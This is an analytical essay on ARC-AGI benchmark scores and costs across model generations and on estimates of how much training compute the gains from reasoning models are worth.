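The organisers of ARC-AGI publish each system's cost per task beside its score, so readers can roughly compare systems at equal cost. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, usually with two attempts.

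The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. The first version has 400 public evaluation puzzles, which may be in any model's training data, and 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles used for the leaderboard. With only 100 puzzles, a difference of a few points between leaderboard scores can easily be due to chance.

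### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, answering in the ordinary way, solved 9% of the public puzzles and 5% of the semi-private ones. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt got a much higher score from the same model, as he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). He had GPT-4o reason about each puzzle and write a Python program for the rule, about 5,000 times per puzzle. He then showed the model the outputs of its 12 most promising failed programs and sampled about 3,000 corrections. The system ran every program on the puzzle's example pairs, kept those that got all the pairs right, and took a vote among their outputs.

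The method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public puzzles when allowed three answers per puzzle, and 48% when allowed two. Greenblatt spent around $40,000 on OpenAI's fees, including trial runs. A smaller version, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, scored 43% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard score is more reliable because GPT-4o had probably seen the public puzzles in training.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, but much of the gain came from Greenblatt's improvements to the method. He estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his first. By that estimate, six days of improvements, including the corrections, cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly 200.

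### The o3 preview

In December 2024 OpenAI had the foundation test an early version of its reasoning model o3. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the table sets them beside other scores on the semi-private puzzles:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 14% |
| o1-preview | 18% |
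| GPT-4o, 2,048 programs per puzzle | 43% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |

The first reasoning models brought small gains on ARC-AGI. o1-preview scored 4 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, and took 14 times as long per puzzle.

The larger o3 run used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. The published token totals imply an average of about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so essentially all the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. The score rose by 12 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o. But the o3 preview was already near the top of the scale, where scores rise more slowly. Measured by the odds of a right answer, the two models gained about equally from more sampling. Their odds grew by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5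 for each tenfold increase, so the preview's advantage came from its much higher starting score.

OpenAI never sold the preview, so the foundation has had to estimate its cost by applying other models' prices to the same token counts. Greenblatt, commenting at the time, put the six-sample run at $20 per task. In March 2025 the foundation switched to o1-pro's price of about $600 per million tokens, which implies about $200 per task for the six-sample run and $34,000 for the larger one. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million, which gives the current estimates of $26 and $4,560.

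### Could more compute have taken GPT-4 this far?

Chollet called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote in the ARC Prize announcement, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He appears to mean training compute, since his next sentences discuss training larger models on more data. If so, the record supports him, because four years of scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4o had raised the score only from 0% to 5%.

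Greenblatt's experiment contradicts part of the claim for inference compute. Sampling, with good prompts and a way to check programs, raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. That covers 38 of the 71 points between GPT-4o's direct answers and the preview's six-sample score. GPT-4o was not a special case. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a search built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which another entrant used to take first place after reading about the 43%. A chart that jumps from 5% to 76% therefore makes the break in the trend look about twice as large as it was.

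The remaining gap is much harder to close by sampling. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70% on the public set, if the trend held that far, which he thought doubtful. Going from 50% to 70% would take 8 doublings of the number of programs. At the same rate, 85% would take around 130 million programs per puzzle. ARC Prize similarly estimated that beating the benchmark would take over 100 million. The gap stays hard to close by sampling at any budget someone might realistically have spent.

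The o3 preview generated about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, in six samples of 56,000 tokens each. GPT-4o would have matched that total if its 2,048 programs had averaged 164 tokens each, but a step-by-step explanation followed by working code would usually be longer. GPT-4o therefore probably wrote more than the o3 preview, yet it scored 33 points lower. If the models were similar in size, which OpenAI has not disclosed, longer output alone can't explain the gap.

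Chollet's reply to Greenblatt, quoted by a commenter beneath the post, is that generating many programs and running each one is program synthesis, a search in which the language model only supplies good guesses. He has long favoured such hybrids. On that view, Greenblatt tested a new kind of system rather than GPT-4 with more compute. But Chollet also suspects that o3 itself searches through possible chains of thought, guided by some scoring model. If he is right, both systems search, and the main difference is that o3 needs fewer attempts.

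### Training on the public puzzles

The preview also had the advantage of training on ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI told the foundation that it had used 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The foundation publishes these puzzles for training, and they are separate from the test puzzles. But the foundation had no version of the model without this training, so it could not measure how much the training helped.

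Specialised training can raise ARC-AGI scores a great deal. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public puzzles. Neither is a general-purpose language model. Specialised methods could also match the preview's 76%, since by December 2024 a combination of low-compute contest entries had scored 81% on a private set of puzzles.

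OpenAI released a different o3 in April 2025 and said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, at least 22 points below the preview. OpenAI had also changed the model, reduced its compute and tuned it for chat. The drop is therefore the most that the ARC training could have contributed, unless those changes raised the score.

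The released o3 is a better comparison for GPT-4o than the preview. At medium effort, it scored 10 points above Greenblatt's 43%, a gap that could be chance with 100 puzzles. But o3 didn't need the thousands of programs, hand-made prompts or outside checks that Greenblatt used. Here, reasoning training mostly lowered the cost of reaching scores that were already possible with search.

### The falling cost of the first version

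In December 2025, a year after the preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% for 67 cents per task at low effort and 91.5% for 91 cents at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Other 2026 entries reached 95% or more for under a dollar. For comparison, the foundation had paid people roughly $5 per task.

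The yearly rate of decline depends heavily on which preview run it starts from:

| From | To | Fall in cost | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 87.5% for $4,560 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% for $11.64 | 390-fold in 12 months | 390 |
| o3 preview, 87.5% for $4,560 | Opus 4.8, 88.0% for $0.67 | 6,800-fold in about 18 months | about 360 |
| o3 preview, 75.7% for $26 | Opus 4.8, 88.0% for $0.67 | 39-fold in about 18 months | about 11 |

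The last row somewhat understates the decline, because Opus 4.8 also scored 12 points more. Even so, most of the decline comes from the shape of the preview's curve. The preview needed 172 times the compute to gain its last 12 points, so any later model with a slightly higher curve could reach 88% without that extra compute. Where the curve is flat, a small rise in the score at each budget greatly lowers the cost of reaching a given score.

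The 390-fold figure is also uncertain because the preview's price is uncertain. With the o1-pro price that the foundation used for most of 2025, it would have been about 2,900-fold. The smaller 11-fold figure is more typical of progress in this period and is close to the 5- to 10-fold yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues found on other benchmarks.

### The second version

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles combine more rules and need more abstraction. At least two members of the public solved every puzzle, while the released o3 solved under 3%. Three later results happen to fall at nearly the same price:

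| Model | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | Mid-2026 | 71.7% | $2.39 |

The score rose by 69 points in little more than a year with no increase in the price per task. All three models are reasoning models, so the comparison can't measure how much scores rose with the first step from non-reasoning models. The later gains on these puzzles did not require spending more per answer, although a dollar may have bought more computation by 2026.

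Higher spending still raised scores at any given time. Chollet and colleagues checked a program from the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly criticise and improve its own solutions. The program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Within months, Opus 4.8 scored 62% at low effort for $1.68 per task.

The best models now score close to 100% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second in November 2026, but gives no costs for these scores. Ten entries since June share the 98.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, so that version no longer separates the leading models.

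### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal, and win in few moves. Scores started near zero again. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led an early ranking at 0.50%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

By September the result depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second one, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for the semi-private games with both:

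| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the maximum effort setting scored highest and cost least. With the adapter, cost fell with each increase in effort. A model that reasons more about each move presumably needs fewer moves, so the cost of a run depends partly on how well the model plays. An evaluator can set a budget for a single question and measure the resulting score, but in a long game a weak model may cost more to run than a strong one.

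The adapter also shows that a chart of best scores can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the lower score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score. On the standard harness, the rise from GPT-5.6 to Astra was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

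The latest scores still depend on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% on the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The foundation plans to release a fourth version of ARC-AGI in early 2027.

### Optimisation and sellers' prices

Developers have strong reasons to train for ARC-AGI. Four of the largest developers reported scores on it in 2025, and the puzzles share a format that is easy to train on. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to the colour that the benchmark assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. They conclude that its training data contained many such puzzles, but can't tell whether Google intended this or how much it raised the score. Costs on ARC-AGI may therefore have fallen faster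 than costs on tasks that models weren't trained for. The released o3 scored 53% on the first version of the benchmark but under 3% on the second, so a score on one version can be a poor guide to performance on another.

A company can also lower its prices without using less computation, by cutting its margin or selling at a loss. The foundation's yearly Kaggle contest avoids this problem by making entrants run their systems on fixed hardware without internet access. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard with a compressed open model, running on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Over the 120 semi-private puzzles, that is at most 24 minutes of processor time per puzzle. Low prices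 on ARC-AGI therefore reflect a real fall in the computation needed, at least for systems built to solve it.

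## How much training compute the reasoning gain is worth

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to combine because ten points on ARC-AGI and ten points on the AIME represent different amounts of progress. Some researchers therefore convert score gains into training compute by estimating how much more compute it would have taken to train an ordinary model to the same score. For early reasoning models, the usual estimate is a factor of about ten. But these models also write many more tokens per answer, and the extra tokens could account for most of that factor.

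### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure to compare improvements that developers make after pre-training, such as better prompts or access to a web browser. Suppose that a model with training compute C scores p, and that an improvement raises its score to p*. If a model without the improvement would need training compute C′ to score p*, then

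compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Both models should have the best balance between size and amount of training text for their compute. Otherwise a developer could have reached the same scores with less compute, and the ratio would be wrong.

Usually nobody has trained an ordinary model that scores exactly p*, so researchers estimate C′ from a curve of score against training compute. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a better way of training a verifier raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 8 points, while using about 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

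Some improvements also make every answer more expensive. Davidson and colleagues list this cost beside the gain but do not subtract it. Their figures for four techniques, all older than o1, imply a rate of exchange between inference and training:

| Technique | Inference compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Orders of inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | up to 10 times | over 9 | 1.05 |
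| AlphaCode with more samples | 1,000 times | over 100 | 1.5 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | 200 times | over 26 | 1.6 |
| An agent that searches over possible programs | about 80 times | over 10 | 1.9 |

The gains are lower bounds, so the true rates could be better than those in the last column. But Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gain from chain of thought, because the large model in that comparison was trained on too little text for its size. They found smaller gains with newer models.

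A very large gain may only mean that extra training does little for a particular benchmark. For Minerva, a Google model with further training on scientific text, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 5 on school word problems and 1,700 on competition mathematics. Adding a majority vote raised these gains to 6 and 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

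### Ho and Berg's estimates

In August 2025, Ho and Berg applied the measure to reasoning models. They fitted an S-curve of score against estimated training compute for models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They used the curve to estimate how much training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the training compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

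OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond can illustrate the calculation. GPT-4o scored 50.6%, or odds of 1.02 to 1, and o1 scored 77.3%, or odds of 3.41 to 1, so the odds rose by a factor of 3.32. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds by 3.5, a slope chosen here to come close to Ho and Berg's result. The gain is then

10^(log 3.32 / log 3.5) ≈ 9

A common estimate for GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If GPT-4o took the same amount, an ordinary model would need about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to match o1.

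The result depends heavily on the slope. If tenfold compute multiplied the odds by 2.5, the same two scores would imply a gain of about 20-fold. If it multiplied them by 5, the gain would be less than 6-fold. A handful of models in one family is too few to estimate the slope precisely enough to distinguish between these values.

Ho and Berg's own estimate of the gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond is about 9. They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 and o3 on that test and two math benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10, and those for the OpenAI models were broadly similar. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

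On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, reasoning models scored essentially no higher on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, which puts the compute-equivalent gain near 1. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. Two benchmarks with little improvement were GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, and a test of creative writing. Creative writing is harder to train for because developers can't easily check it automatically, but this doesn't explain every result, since reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. Most benchmarks have short, checkable answers, so reasoning may help with a smaller share of ordinary work than of benchmarks.

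### Comparison with earlier advances

Ho and Berg think the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts the transformer's gain at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, which would make it at least as large as the central estimate for reasoning. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Josephson measures gains by how well a model predicts text, while Ho and Berg use benchmark scores. The transformer's advantage also grows with training compute, so which gain is larger depends on the scale at which they are compared.

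A tenfold gain would still be unusual. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while 10 times.

The gain is less exceptional when compared with the yearly rate of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o. Over seven months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3.8 at the tenfold rate and 9.8 at the fiftyfold rate. A gain of 9 or 10 is well above the best guess and about at the top of the range. The best guess also covers the period of reasoning models, so it doesn't isolate the trend before them.

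### Errors in the estimates

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had too few models to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. Some models' training data may have included benchmark questions, which would distort both the curve and the scores compared with it.

They also had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from. They treat GPT-4o as the starting point for o3 but say it could well have been GPT-4.1. The choice matters because, on Epoch AI's capabilities index, o3 is 17.7 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o but only 9.5 above GPT-4.1. For Claude, they assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described the version without extended thinking as an upgrade of the earlier model. If Anthropic made other improvements in the four months between the two releases, the estimate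 includes them as gains from reasoning.

Ho and Berg point out an error that works in the opposite direction. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to match a reasoning model.

### How much the extra tokens would be worth

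The estimates above compare a reasoning model that writes long answers with a hypothetical larger model that writes short ones, so they don't hold inference compute constant. Ho and Berg acknowledge this and give token counts for the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. With extended thinking, it therefore wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

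No published source makes the next calculation, which combines these token counts with the exchange rate between inference and training compute. If r orders of magnitude of inference are worth one order of training, then

equivalent training compute = (ratio of tokens)^(1/r)

At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4, 20 times the tokens are worth 8.5 times the training compute, and 60 times are worth 19. That range includes the whole measured gain of about 10. Other rates give different results:

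| Orders of inference per order of training | Worth of 20 times the tokens | Worth of 60 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate) | 8.5 | 19 |
| 1.16 (from his token counts) | 13 | 34 |
| 1 (Villalobos and Atkinson, most favourable to inference) | 20 | 60 |
| 2 (Villalobos and Atkinson, least favourable) | 4.5 | 7.7 |

At the rate of 1.4, using 20 times the tokens explains just short of the tenfold gain, leaving a factor of about 1.2 unexplained. The last rate is the only one that falls short at both token ratios, leaving a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 unexplained.

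However, the calculation is partly circular, because Ruiloba Portilla's data include reasoning models and his rate therefore already contains some of the effect being isolated. Villalobos and Atkinson's rates don't have this problem, because they date from 2023. The rates implied by Davidson and colleagues' table don't have it either, and by those rates the extra tokens are worth between 5 and 50 times the training compute.

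A more serious problem is that an ordinary model may not be able to make use of 60 times as many tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA stayed well below o1-preview's even when Epoch AI had it generate far more tokens. The older rates also come partly from methods that need a reliable way to check answers or run a search, while a reasoning model gets its gain from a single chain of thought. The calculation shows that reasoning models gained about as much as one would expect from that much extra inference if a model could use it well, but not that a developer could have gotten the same gain without reasoning training.

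The close match for Claude also hides two differences that partly cancel out. Ho and Berg find that the gain splits roughly evenly between the step from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and the step of turning extended thinking on. The two factors multiply, so each step accounts for about 3.2 of a total gain of 10:

| Step | Increase in tokens | Predicted gain at a rate of 1.4 | Measured gain |
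|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking | 2–3 times | 1.6–2.2 | about 3.2 |
| Turning extended thinking on | 10–20 times | 5.2–8.5 | about 3.2 |

Without extended thinking, the new model gained about 1.5 to 2 times as much as expected from its longer answers. Reasoning training may have made each token more useful, or Anthropic may have improved the model in other ways. Extended thinking then added less than expected from the exchange rate, which would make sense if returns diminish as answers get longer.

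The extra tokens explain less of the gain for o1. In Artificial Analysis's tests, o1 wrote eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which at a rate of 1.4 is worth about 4.4 times the training compute. This leaves a factor of about 2 of the ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond unexplained. That factor would be smaller if o1 wrote more than eight times as much on those questions, which is likely at its high setting.

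### Whether inference should count against the gain

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with thinking mode on, which outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about seven and a half months after that model's release. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its price per token was similar and it generated many more tokens.

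Scher accepts that comparing models at their highest reasoning effort makes recent ones look more efficient to train, but doesn't consider this a major problem for judging catastrophic risk. A dangerous task may cost so little to run that only a model's ability to do it matters. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A commenter on the post replies that training compute was useful mainly as a proxy for the cost of reaching a capability, and that reasoning models have weakened the link between the two. The commenter argues that running costs do matter for most economically useful tasks.

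Both views are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A government that limits training compute needs to know what a developer can achieve within the limit, including by using a lot of inference compute on each answer, so the full tenfold gain is the relevant number. Judging whether reasoning models are on trend at a fixed amount of compute per answer requires excluding the part of the gain that came from longer answers.

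### Newer models

No comparable estimate seems to have appeared for the reasoning models of 2026, partly because developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training. Epoch AI says there is too little public data to work out a reliable trend. Ruiloba Portilla still used the tenfold figure in August 2026.

Epoch AI's capabilities index allows a rough calculation, which again is not a published estimate. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on similar amounts of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. From 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the index rises from 115.4 to 129.0, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The slope is 10.8 points between the two smaller models and only 4.6 between the two larger ones. Applying these slopes to pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models gives:

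| Pair | Difference in index | Gain at 8 points per tenfold | Gain at 10.8 to 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 | 5 | 3–18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6.6 | 7 | 4–28 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and o1 | 13.3 | 46 | 17–800 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 (2026) | 15.1 | 78 | 25–2,000 |

The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison because both versions are the same size and Alibaba released them on the same day. Its gain of about 5 is somewhat below Ho and Berg's central estimate. The DeepSeek figure is probably too low because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier reasoning model. The GPT-5.5 figure is the least reliable because the two versions may not share a base model.

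This method gives 46 for o1, compared with Ho and Berg's 9 on GPQA Diamond, so the 78 for GPT-5.5 is not evidence that the gain has grown. All the reasoning models score above the largest Llama model, so the calculation extends the slope beyond the data. If extra pre-training adds few points at that level, the compute-equivalent gain becomes very large for the same reason that Minerva's did.

Results from small models suggest that the gain will change with newer models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning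 compute, and rose more steeply for models with more pre-training. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If this holds for much larger models, the same reinforcement learning adds more points to a stronger base model, and an estimate based on GPT-4o may not apply to its successors.

Reinforcement learning has probably also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that OpenAI had little reason to economise on it for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total training cost. Better methods could raise the compute-equivalent gain. If newer models also reach a given score with fewer tokens, less of that gain would come from extra inference.

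The compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown. Ho and Berg could treat a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart as having almost the same training compute, but that isn't true of every later model. Scher names Grok 4 as a model that used a lot of compute after pre-training. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, total training compute doubles. A reasoning model that matches an ordinary model with ten times its pre-training compute then has only a fivefold gain.

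## How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reasoning training can raise a model's score by helping it do better with the same number of tokens or by teaching it to make good use of many more. The tenfold compute-equivalent gain includes both effects. In October 2025, Ord separated them for one pair of models and found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement on three benchmarks.

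### Comparing two Claude models at the same length

The method needs scores for a reasoning model at several answer lengths and a score for the model it came from. Ord used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, like Ho and Berg, treated the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model it came from. He plotted each score against the average number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points for 3.7 Sonnet lie near a straight line, s(x) = a + b log₁₀ x, and the single point for 3.5 Sonnet lies slightly below it.

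Let s₀ be the older model's score, x₀ the number of tokens it wrote, and x₁ the number the reasoning model wrote at its longest setting. The total gain then has two parts:

gain at equal length = s(x₀) − s₀

gain from longer answers = s(x₁) − s(x₀) = b log₁₀(x₁ / x₀)

Ord's results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
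|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

At a fixed number of tokens, 3.7 Sonnet scored 4 to 9 points higher than a model four months older. Comparing two models can't show whether that gain is on trend, because that depends on how fast earlier models had been improving at the same length.

The shares also depend on how long the longest answers are. On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so the line rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. If Anthropic had capped answers at three times the older model's length, then by the same line length would account for 9 points of the gain and training for 6, making length's share 60%. With a cap of ten times, length's share would be 76%. Longer answers account for more than half of the gain on this benchmark once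 they are about twice as long as the older model's.

### Why Ho and Berg found an even split

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg split the gain roughly evenly between training and longer answers. They credit training with the whole step to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. But that step also brought a two- to threefold increase in tokens, which Ord counts as longer answers.

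Ord's slopes give a rough idea of how much this matters. On MATH level 5, doubling or tripling the length of an answer is worth 6 to 9 points. Moving those points to the training side gives training 12 to 15 of the 34 points. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Training's share, by Ord's method | Training's share if it includes the longer answers written with thinking off |
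|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 18% | 34–44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38% | 50–67% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 27–37% |

For GPQA Diamond, Ord says only that the longest answers took more than ten times the compute, so the range assumes 10 to 30 times. The second set of shares averages a little under half, so most of the disagreement comes from those extra tokens. The choice of unit may explain the rest. Ord divides the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide it in equivalent training compute. On an S-curve, gaining a percentage point takes more compute near either end of the scale than in the middle.

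### One pair of models and a straight line

3.7 Sonnet wrote more than its predecessor at every setting, so Ord had no measurement of it at its predecessor's length and had to extend the line to the left of the data by a factor of two or three. If the true curve flattens there, 3.7 Sonnet would score higher at that length than the line predicts, and the gain at equal length would be larger.

This matters most on the mock AIME, where 3.5 Sonnet scored near the bottom of the scale, so Ord also fitted S-curves. With each one, the gain at equal length was substantially smaller than the gain from longer answers, both in points and as a ratio. The 92% figure is therefore less reliable than the finding that longer answers contributed more.

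Ord assumes that 3.7 Sonnet came from 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has not confirmed. He argues that his conclusion would only be stronger if Anthropic started from a better model. Some of the 4 to 9 points he assigns to training would then come from that model, and reasoning training would have contributed even less at equal length. That is right for those points, but a better starting model might also make better use of long answers. If so, some of the other 15 to 45 points would not come from reasoning training either.

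The larger limitation is that the result covers only one early reasoning model from one company. Ord suggests extending the analysis to other developers' models and, more importantly, to later generations of reasoning models. Outsiders can't easily do this, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning, which would make the effect of reinforcement learning look larger than it is.

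### Credit for learning to use long answers

Ord's split credits training only with what it adds at the old length. One could also take the two steps in the opposite order, by first giving the untrained model 30 times as many tokens and then training it. Let u be the number of points that 3.5 Sonnet would gain on MATH level 5 from the extra tokens alone. The gains over its actual score are then:

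| | Old length | 30 times the old length |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 0 | u |
| With reasoning training | 6 | 34 |

Ord counts the gain from training first, which gives training 6 points and longer answers 28. Counting length first would instead give length whatever the model gains from longer answers without reasoning training, and give training the rest of the 34 points. Ord's data don't include that gain from length alone, but it is probably small, since GPT-4o stayed well below o1-preview on GPQA even when Epoch AI had it write far more. If it is zero, training gets all 34 points when length is counted first. Averaging the two orders, a common way of dividing a joint effect, would then give training 20 points, or 59%.

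Ord's order holds answers at the old length, so it is the right one for judging how much a reasoning model improves when spending per answer stays fixed. The opposite order is the right one for judging whether a developer could have got the same jump by paying for more tokens without the training, which it almost certainly could not. Ord accepts that training made the long chains of thought productive, but argues that someone still has to pay for the tokens each time the model runs.

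### What more reinforcement learning adds

The first reasoning models used little reinforcement learning, so later models might have gained more from additional training than from longer answers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 provides some evidence on this in a chart of AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, which appears beside the chart of accuracy against thinking time.

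*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes of the two charts. Accuracy rises by about 60 points with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, but by only 33 points, from about 33% to 66%, with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. A k-fold increase in RL compute is therefore worth about as much as a √k-fold increase in inference compute. For example, 10,000 times the RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the inference compute.

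The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times the compute. Both figures are far above 100, so the conclusion is the same.

In a revised version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reproduces a later copy of the charts with relative values on the compute axes. These values confirm that both charts cover about a 100-fold increase in compute. He also checks the slope against a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 on the o1 chart.

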